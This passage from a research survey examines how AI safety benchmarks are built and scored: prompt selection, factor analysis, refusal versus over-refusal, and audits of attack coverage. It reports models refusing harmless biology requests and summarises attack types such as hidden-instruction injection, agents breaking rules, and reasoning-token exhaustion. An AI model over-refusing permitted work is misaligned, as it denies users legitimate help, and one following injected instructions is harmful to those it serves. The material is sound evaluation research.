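They also tried fixed subsets, which are the same for every model and easier to publish. Choosing the prompts with the most total information worked badly on Anthropic Red Team, where 51 such prompts reached only 0.68, less than random prompts did. Prompts with high totals may all be informative about the same middling models, so the subset measures those models repeatedly and the rest poorly. A better rule, which reached 0.87, adds at each step the prompt that most reduces the models' combined standard errors,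 given the prompts already chosen. Ranking prompts individually and keeping the best may therefore produce a worse benchmark than drawing them at random.

### How much of a prompt's discrimination survives

Selecting prompts for high estimated discrimination favours those whose estimates are too high by chance, just as selecting for high ASR does. *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) simulated students taking adaptive tests of 20 questions, with the true properties of every question known. When the tests drew on 788 questions whose properties had been estimated from 500 students, more than 90% of the questions chosen for some students of average ability had overestimated discrimination. The tests appeared to provide about 30% more information than they did over much of the ability range, and almost 40% more at worst. The errors in the students' estimated abilities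 changed little in that range, so overestimated discrimination mainly makes a short test look more precise than it is.

*The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* gives 500 test-takers as the usual recommendation for this model, and few safety studies have close to that many. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) recommends at least 200. Its fit of the two-parameter model to 15 language models never converged and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated queries reduce the noise in each model's responses but don't add independent test-takers.

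In the largest study of safety benchmarks so far, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. To measure the shrinkage directly, they randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the IRT model to each half separately. They then took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten random splits.

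| Benchmark | Without priors on the prompts | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The loss without priors is so large because some prompts happen to divide the models perfectly. If every model above a certain ability responds safely and every model below it fails, a larger $a$ always fits better, and the estimate grows without limit. With fewer than 100 models in each half, this can easily happen by chance. The priors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added make extreme values of $a$ and $b$ implausible, so it takes more evidence to produce an extreme estimate.

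Even with priors, the loss is considerable, because a prompt's information depends on the square of its discrimination, $a$. If $a$ falls from 2 to 1.36, which is 68% of its original value, the prompt's maximum information falls from 1.0 to 0.46. If $a$ fell to 28% of its original value, maximum information would fall to 0.08. The 68% may also be optimistic for a model from a new developer. The panel includes 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a random split puts some of them in each half, so the halves are more alike than two independent panels would be.

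A likelihood-ratio test strongly rejects equal discrimination across prompts on each of the eight benchmarks. But on seven of them, the equal-discrimination model scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for every extra parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and keep the two-parameter model, since estimated discrimination varies about tenfold within each benchmark. Both results can be right, because prompts do differ in discrimination but about 170 LLMs are too few to measure each prompt's value well.

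### Do chosen prompts beat random ones?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested adaptive selection on held-out models, using 75% of the models to estimate the prompts' values. Scores estimated from about ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than scores from ten random prompts on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (a test of over-refusal). Their rank correlations with the full benchmarks were 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 prompts, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

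They also made three fixed tests of 25 prompts each, one for each of three abilities found in a factor analysis. Compared with random prompts, the fixed tests had a clearly lower error for the ability they call refusal strictness (0.047 against 0.062), but a negligibly lower one for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067).

On HarmBench, chosen prompts beat random ones in this study but not in the one by Spagliardi and colleagues. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the 18% to 34% advantage is in the error of the estimated score, while Spagliardi and colleagues measured only the ranking. An estimate can be several points closer to the true score without changing any model's rank. The ranking results for chosen prompts are similar, at 0.92 or more with ten prompts in one study and 0.90 with 17 in the other.

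Rankings on HarmBench are also easy to reproduce with random prompts, which seems to be because the models' scores vary widely. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models vary little, but in the HELM results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected for six leading models, HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. With 17 random prompts, a score near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.12, which is small compared with that range. On Anthropic Red Team, the same six models scored between 0.96 and 1.00. Even with 51 random prompts, a score near 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.024, more than half the entire range, so the choice of prompts affects the ranking much more than on HarmBench.

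The number of models used to estimate the prompts' values probably also contributes. Spagliardi and colleagues had 67 for HarmBench, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had roughly twice as many. This might also explain the odd result on SafetyBench, where only 19 models remained for estimating the values of 11,435 prompts and random prompts did far better. The studies used different responses and judges too, so settling the question requires running both procedures on the same table of verdicts.

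Studies of capability benchmarks have found random selection hard to beat, although *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) notes that results vary from sample to sample, so an unlucky one can rank models badly. A random sample seems reasonable for someone who can run 50 or 100 prompts. Adaptive selection is most useful when someone can run only ten or twenty and the models' scores on the benchmark are close together.

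### Values that belong to the panel

A prompt's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular set of models responds to it, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as properties of the prompt itself. For example, the earlier prompt with $a=2$ and $b=0$ provides 1.0 unit of information about a model with an ability of 0, but only 0.01 about a model with an ability of 3, which responds safely 99.8% of the time. A hundred such prompts would provide as much information about the safer model as one well-matched prompt. A short test chosen using this year's models may therefore be nearly useless for next year's if those are much safer.

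*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this situation on seven capability datasets. It selected prompts using only the weaker models (the bottom 50% or 70%) and then tried them on the top 30%. Random selection did better than all but one of the other methods, and that one did poorly when the old and new models were alike. In both safety studies, the held-out models were a random sample of the panel, so they were no newer or safer than the rest. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a short test would work on the next generation. Holding out the most recent models would be a simple way to test this.

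High discrimination doesn't make a prompt valid either, because it only means that results on the prompt agree with results on the rest of the benchmark. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, the most discriminating prompts measure that wrong thing most efficiently. WMDP asks about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and a model scores as safe on a question by getting it wrong, so the 78-prompt version, like the full test, ranks ignorant models as the safest. Mazeika and colleagues tested HarmBench's requests with 16 attack methods, while HELM sends the requests as they are. Even a perfect short version of HELM's test would not measure resistance to those attacks.

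A short test can also cover fewer risks than the full benchmark. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories, and six prompts can cover at most six of them. If a new model were generally safe but gave detailed help in one of the other 308, the short test might rank it correctly but miss that failure.

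## What the differences between models are about

When models score differently on a safety benchmark, the cause may be a difference in safety, in how readily they refuse any request, in general ability, or merely in how they word their refusals. To find out which, researchers check what else correlates with the benchmark's scores.

### Factor analysis

Suppose a school tests its students on vocabulary, reading, algebra and geometry. Students who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on reading, and students who do well on algebra tend to do well on geometry, but scores on the first pair correlate only weakly with scores on the second. Factor analysis would find these two groups and explain the correlations by two hidden quantities, called factors. The researcher has to name the factors, and might call these verbal and mathematical ability. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures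 how closely the test's scores follow that factor. If a single factor explained all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would mean a correlation of 0.72. If the actual correlations are far from such products, one factor is not enough.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this method to eight benchmarks and 134 models. They used the two-parameter model to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then analysed the correlations between the eight sets of abilities. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. With three factors, the benchmarks group like this:

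| Benchmark | What it tests | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
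| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusal of harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

One common criterion favours three factors, and a variant of it favours two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between them, but every check they ran rejects a single factor.

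The groups don't always match the benchmarks' descriptions. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but its results group with those of TruthfulQA. The truthfulness factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names only summarise these patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

### Refusal and over-refusal

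Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in much the same way. Both have a negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. A model does well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance that goes along with over-refusal, which is between 45% and 59%. (The study used 296 HarmBench prompts, about as many as remain without the copyright items, so ignorance of song lyrics probably plays no part in this.)

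A test with only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, and averaging its score with that of an over-refusal test may not help much. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and only one tests over-refusal. The table shows three invented models on those six tests, assuming each model refuses at the same rate on all five harmful-request tests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of the six tests | Average of the two rates |
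|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80% | 95% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Cautious | 95% | 50% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | 50% |

In the six-test average, the cautious model comes first, and the model that refuses everything beats the selective one. A model's average rises if it refuses one more harmful request in a hundred, even if it also refuses four more harmless ones. If the two rates are weighted equally, the selective model comes first and the one that refuses everything comes last. Equal weights are also a choice, and someone worried mainly about weapons might reasonably choose others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators to justify their weights and to report abilities separately when benchmarks measure different things.

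They also tried reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a refusal earns a point, as it does on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. With 25 adaptively chosen prompts, the correlation with the full ranking on the combined score rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The combined score became easier to reproduce because all its parts measured strictness. But it also rewarded refusing harmless requests, so no developer should want to maximise it.

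The formula for a score can reward indiscriminate answers too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

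$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

On R-Judge, $\pi$ is 52.7% and the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly, gives the constant answer 0.5.

### A factor that may come from the scoring

AdvBench unexpectedly falls in the contextual-harm group, even though it tests refusal of harmful requests, like HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. It shares a scoring method with Health-ORSC. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases such as "I cannot".

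Suppose two models each refuse 95% of the requests on both tests. One always uses a phrase that the program recognises, and the other words a fifth of its refusals differently, so it scores 76% on both. If a recognised refusal counts as a pass on each test, such differences in wording would create a correlation between the two tests' scores. They could also explain why these two benchmarks don't share the trade-off with over-refusal, because a model that words its refusals unusually doesn't necessarily answer more harmless requests.

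This explanation is an inference, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list the scoring methods but don't discuss them as a possible cause of the third factor. Scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because contextual harm correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, which they measured with other kinds of judge. Still, the factor depends mainly on one correlation of 0.58 between two benchmarks. Having a language model score the same AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses would test the explanation directly. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, the third factor would mostly reflect how models word their refusals.

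### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Factor analysis of whole benchmarks can't show whether the items within each one measure the same thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) investigated this for HELM Safety in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the benchmark's published results for 81 models to examine whether its score isolates a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets might measure models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three of them are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94% on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest. The average on HarmBench is 67%, so most of the information about how models differ in refusal comes from that dataset.

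Stewart and colleagues used 398 of HarmBench's 400 items, which fall into three types: 199 plain requests, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 copyright items. They hid a fifth of the responses and tested how well various statistical models predicted them. The best statistical model that gave each LLM a single ability assigned the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. Giving each LLM a separate ability for each type of item raised that probability to 77%. Using seven abilities, one for each category of harm, improved the prediction only slightly more.

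Most of the separation seems to come from the copyright items. Ability on plain requests correlates at 0.79 with ability on contextual ones, but ability on copyright items correlates at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, as in the lyrics example. When they removed the copyright items, separate abilities still predicted better than a single one in all five random splits of the data, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. They don't claim that this small difference proves there are two distinct attributes. Without the copyright items, HarmBench may come fairly close to measuring a single attribute.

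When the copyright items are included, very different models can get the same total. A model that refuses all 298 dangerous requests but reproduces every copyrighted text passes 75% of the items, and so does a model that reproduces no copyrighted texts but helps with 100 of the dangerous requests. The single ability that Spagliardi and colleagues estimated for HarmBench combines refusing dangerous requests with not reproducing copyrighted text.

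Stewart and colleagues also checked whether models from different developers are equally likely to pass each item when they have the same overall ability. They sorted the models into three ability bands and, within each band, compared the odds of passing for 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. To account for testing many items, they flagged a difference only if it exceeded the largest difference on any item in 95% of datasets simulated with no developer effect.

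On this test, 13 of the 398 items favoured one developer's models over equally able models from the other. When Stewart and colleagues matched models by their ability on the relevant type of item, only one flagged item remained, a contextual request. A second method flagged 17 items before this matching and two after it, both plain requests. When they matched by harm category instead, the main method flagged two cybercrime items, and the second method flagged four cybercrime items and one misinformation item. The paper reports these counts by category but doesn't identify the items.

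Combining different abilities into one score can produce such flags even if no item is unfair. If OpenAI's models did better on copyright and Anthropic's did better on everything else, OpenAI's would tend to pass more copyright items than Anthropic's models with the same total. But the drop from 13 items to one doesn't prove that the developers' models are otherwise alike. Matching on copyright ability would also hide a real difference in how the two companies handle copyright, and with 11 models in three bands, each band has fewer than four on average. The raw averages, 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic, are therefore weak evidence of which company's models are better at refusing dangerous requests.

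### Refusing more without distinguishing better

A benchmark can test over-refusal directly by pairing each risky request with a harmless one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) does this for biology with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for help with the same kind of protein-design task on three different targets. The benign target is an ordinary human protein, the borderline one comes from a pathogen that requires high-level containment or is a public-health priority, and the dual-use one is a toxin or comes from one of the most strictly regulated pathogens.

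In May 2026 they tested 18 frontier models and one older open model, with five responses per prompt. The refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, which is close to the widest spread a benchmark can have. To measure whether the models refused the right prompts, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's $J$:

$$J=\text{refusal rate on risky prompts}-\text{refusal rate on benign prompts}$$

A model that refuses both kinds of prompts equally often has a $J$ of 0, and a perfect model has a $J$ of 1. $J$ is the average of the two rates from the invented example, rescaled, so the selective model there has a $J$ of 0.75 and the one that refuses everything has a $J$ of 0. The table gives $J$ for two sets of risky prompts, the dual-use ones and 15 others that explicitly ask for something harmful.

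| Model | Refused overall | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | $J$, dual-use | $J$, explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
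| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate because it refuses almost everything. Grok 4.20 comes seventh by refusal rate but first by $J$. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and most of the increase came from benign prompts. A tester who looked only at refusals might mistake this increase for an improvement.

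The dual-use prompts all retain a legitimate research purpose, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. The 15 explicitly harmful prompts have no such purpose, and they change the order considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from eighth to second among the 19 models, and GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth to 16th. Grok 4.20 comes first on both versions and Kimi K2.6 is in the lower half on both, so the finding that refusal rate misorders models holds on either version, although the exact ranking differs. Weidener and colleagues work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and are concerned about refusals that interrupt automated research, so it would be useful for independent biologists to judge which prompts deserve a refusal.

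The benchmark also tests the service through which a model is accessed. Almost all refusals by the Claude models (99.8%) fall under one reason, safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think this may reflect filters in Anthropic's service as well as the models' training. The same model might give different results without those filters.

Finally, a response can give partial help instead of refusing or helping fully. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help in 64% of the dual-use responses and full help in 16%. A refusal rate counts both as failures to refuse, although Weidener and colleagues haven't established how useful the partial help would be to someone with bad intentions.

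### General ability

Models also differ in knowledge and reasoning, which can affect safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this. Ren and colleagues combined 12 tests of ability into one score, which captured about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed general ability. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could use such benchmarks for "safetywashing", or presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety.

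The correlations with capability varied a lot between kinds of benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which was treated as a test of alignment with human preferences. It was between −0.28 and −0.43 for three jailbreak attacks on HarmBench's requests, so the more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. For WMDP, where wrong answers count as safe, it was between −0.81 and −0.88.

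With 26 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.39 away from zero to be statistically significant, and only one of the three jailbreak correlations was. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and the correlations would probably be weaker among models of similar ability.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero. More capable models may really be better at recognising danger, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues reply that such a property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on other problems. This argument is about how to spend research effort, and a company choosing between two existing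 models may still want to know which one recognises danger better.

Wang and colleagues later tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on agent benchmarks and found that how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with ability depends on which statistic one computes from the same answers. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model labels correctly.

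Their results also show that small panels can mislead. That correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 with their first nine models. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, another agent benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A benchmark builder with a panel of ten models should be cautious about any claim based on such correlations.

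### Refusal as a target in its own right

A benchmark builder can reply that refusing harmful requests is worth measuring even if the score also reflects other attributes. Stewart and colleagues accept much of this. They chose refusal as a strong candidate for a single measurable attribute because developers deliberately train models to refuse. They also accept that a mixed score can still support narrower claims about particular behaviours, but they object to treating it as a measure of one attribute.

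There is also good evidence that tests of refusal have something in common beyond a general readiness to refuse. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both go along with over-refusal, so part of their agreement might come from that. The usual formula for removing the effect of a third variable gives

$$\frac{0.89-0.77\times0.67}{\sqrt{(1-0.77^2)(1-0.67^2)}}\approx0.79$$

Among models with the same score on OR-Bench-Hard, the correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would thus still be about 0.79. Some of this correlation may reflect strictness that OR-Bench-Hard doesn't capture, but probably not all of it. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues similarly found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts, although the margin of error was wide (0.17 to 0.97). They interpret this as agreement between two tests of harmful compliance,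 not as evidence of general safety.

A builder who says their benchmark measures refusal can therefore defend the claim that one model refuses more of a certain set of harmful requests than another. To support the claim that the model is safer, the builder should at least also report how often each model refuses comparable harmless requests, and keep the copyright items separate. For example, refusals of the dual-use prompts alone would not distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.7, because both refused all of them, but a biologist working on human proteins would immediately notice a difference between the two models.

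## Audits of what benchmarks contain

The evidence so far about what benchmarks measure has come from models' answers. An audit instead examines the benchmarks themselves: their prompts, the attacks they include, the risks they are meant to test and how they calculate scores. An auditor can therefore notice a harm that no prompt asks about, which no score would reveal.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

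In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, GretelAI and AILuminate. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each, or 8,175 in total. They embedded the prompts and used UMAP to place them on a two-dimensional map, where similar prompts should lie close together. They then grouped the points into clusters using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. GPT-4 read four prompts from each cluster and labelled the cluster from Aegis 2.0's list of harms.

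Bennion and colleagues settled on six clusters. They name five as hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The sixth is probably controlled substances, which they mention as a neighbour of criminal planning. GretelAI's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. Bennion and colleagues conclude that WildGuardMix "excels in self-harm detection", but having many prompts on a subject doesn't show that those prompts detect failures well.

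To choose between possible set-ups, they used the silhouette score. If $a$ is a prompt's mean distance to the others in its cluster, and $b$ is its mean distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster, its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The set-up they chose had an average score of 0.470, which is the score of a prompt whose nearest other cluster is about 1.9 times as far away as its own. This suggests clear separation but may overstate it, because they set UMAP to produce tight clusters, and they acknowledge that it can distort distances. They also tried several set-ups and looked for the highest scores, which makes the clusters look more distinct than an arbitrary choice would.

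Several set-ups scored about equally well, so Bennion and colleagues picked the fastest, which used the embedding model MiniLM. But two embedding models with the same silhouette score can group the prompts differently, for example one by harm and the other by format. This is a concern here because the median prompt has between 55 and 136 characters in three of the datasets, but over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two with the most distinctive subjects. To measure how much the clusters depend on the embedding model, one could repeat the grouping with MPNet, the other model they tried, and count how many pairs of prompts stay together.

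The number of clusters is also uncertain. The silhouette score was highest at six, while the elbow method, which picks the point where adding clusters stops helping much, gave five. If two clusters merged, a dataset's apparent gap in one of them could disappear. A harm missing from all five datasets can't form a cluster, so finding gaps they share requires a list of harms from another source.

### A table of attack types

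Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built such a list from 932 papers about attacks on language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the attacks, and merging different names for the same attack left 2,521. GCG alone appeared under 29 names. They sorted these attacks into 507 techniques, 106 of which they added themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them. They then arranged the techniques in a table of 24 cells, by the attacker's goal and the kind of defence the technique gets around.

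They then read the documentation of three benchmarks to place them in the table. HarmBench (H) tests whether models produce harmful text, while InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Each number is the count of techniques in that cell.

| Attacker's aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or sound | Instructions hidden in outside data | Model internals |
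|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells (25%), but those six cells contain 409 of the 507 techniques (81%). Of these, 364 are in cells covered by HarmBench and 45 are in cells covered by the agent benchmarks. Without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly, the figures fall to 17% of cells and 55% of techniques.

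The 81% counts every technique in a cell as covered once a benchmark covers the cell, so even this figure doesn't mean that the benchmarks use 409 techniques. HarmBench, one of these benchmarks, has 18 attack methods, so it can include at most 18 of the 507 techniques by name, or under 4%.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because the number of techniques in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. This is a good objection to the 81%, but counting cells has a similar problem, because it gives the single technique for disrupting a service with disguised text as much weight as the 125 for getting harmful output that way. The result also depends on how finely the table is divided. Splitting rows or columns can raise coverage, although Iyer and colleagues say it can only lower it. If they split the "harmful output" row into two kinds of harm, and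 HarmBench covered both, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%.

The sorting seems fairly reliable at the level of cells. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86% of them and the same technique for 70%. But the cell for extracting information with instructions hidden in outside data is empty, although 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases use this kind of attack. This suggests a problem with the boundaries between cells, since the missing techniques are probably in the row for hijacking tools.

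InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues also write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. That is true only of HarmBench, which shares no cells with the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells because, like HarmBench, they test disguised or persuasive requests for harmful output.

The largest gaps are the row for disrupting the service and the column for model internals. Some published attacks in that row make a model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while its answers remain correct. A judge who reads only the answers would record no failure, so a benchmark for these attacks has to measure cost and delay. Attacks on model internals often require access to the model's weights, which outside testers of a commercial model don't have.

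However, the claim that these categories lack any standard test goes beyond the six benchmarks examined. BenchOverflow, which Iyer and colleagues cite as evidence that such attacks work, measures how readily ordinary text prompts make models produce excessive output. SafeRAG, a benchmark for systems that look up documents, includes a denial-of-service attack.

### What agent benchmarks test

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks, including SafeRAG, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They searched for agent benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026 and recorded which of ten risks each one mainly tests. A benchmark can count towards more than one risk.

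| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal by breaking rules | 4 |
| Effects on the physical or digital environment | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

Robustness here means that an agent acts safely however the task is worded, and that a small early mistake doesn't grow into a dangerous one. Seven benchmarks touch on this, but none has it as a main target.

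A category can contain many benchmarks and still cover a narrow range of situations. All nine benchmarks for interacting agents run in sandboxes and give the agents a fixed set of tools. The memory benchmarks mostly test whether an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory. None tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarises its history, which can happen without an attacker. All three benchmarks for environmental effects are about household robots.

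The same pattern holds across the full collection of 40 benchmarks. Thirty-four use sandboxes and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four measure only safety, and just one explicitly tests over-refusal.

The first author assigned the categories alone. Three language models then reviewed them and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models saw the existing answers. The counts for small categories could therefore change if someone else categorized the entries.

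### Do benchmarks on the same risk rank models alike?

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm tests harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. They measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They report a $W$ of 0.10 ($p=0.94$) for the eleven models with complete results, and conclude that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory judgments about safety.

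Benchmarks for different risks can rank models differently without contradicting each other, since a model may refuse harmful requests but still follow instructions hidden in a web page. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and InjecAgent hardly separates these models. Ten of the twelve had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, Grok 4.20 failed one of 50 cases, and Llama 4 Maverick had an ASR of 42%. InjecAgent therefore ties 45 of the 66 pairs of models, and ten of the other 21 pairs differ only because of Grok's single failure.

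The AgentDojo results are also odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an ASR of 100% on it, although none of them failed any case on InjecAgent. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the difference may be real. But Li, Fung and colleagues calculated the ASR as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which is correct only if that score is the share of attacks that a model resisted. If it is the share that succeeded, the three models' ASRs are 0%, and Grok's is 60% instead of 40%.

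This would change the main result. Recalculating $W$ from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. Reversing AgentDojo's scores raises it to about 0.56 ($p\approx0.01$), mostly because Grok would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the high ASRs are genuine because four of AgentDojo's five sets of tasks rank the models in similar orders ($\tau$ between 0.76 and 0.92), but reversed scores would produce the same similarity. Reading a few of the agents' logs would settle the question. Until someone does, the low $W$ is weak evidence that agent benchmarks disagree.

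Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agreed closely on plain harmful requests, but AdvBench grouped separately.

### One name for different statistics

Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, focusing mainly on scoring. The catalogue records each statistic's name, how the benchmark calculates it, and how that calculation differs from the usual definition. Solanke describes 15 families of statistics that are easy to confuse, and rates the risk of confusion as very high for five of them: attack success, safety scores, refusal rates, bias scores and combined scores.

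A "safety score" can be the share of cases in which a model doesn't reveal forbidden information, an equally weighted average of several aspects of a student's safety, or a weighted score for medical advice. To measure attack success, some benchmarks count every successful prompt, while others count each successful strategy once. Counting goals instead of prompts makes the same kind of difference.

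A high refusal rate is good on SafetyPrompts, which contains harmful requests, while a high over-refusal rate is bad on OR-Bench, which contains harmless ones. A careful reader would probably notice the difference in the names, but a program that averages every column labelled "refusal" would combine the two rates.

Conversely, one set of answers sometimes produces several statistics that look like separate evidence. NESSiE, for example, scores whether a model withholds forbidden information, provides permitted information, and does both in a matched pair of cases. If a model does each 80% of the time, it could do both in 60% to 80% of the pairs. The combined figure is useful because a model can't do well on it by always refusing, but it comes from the same answers as the other two.

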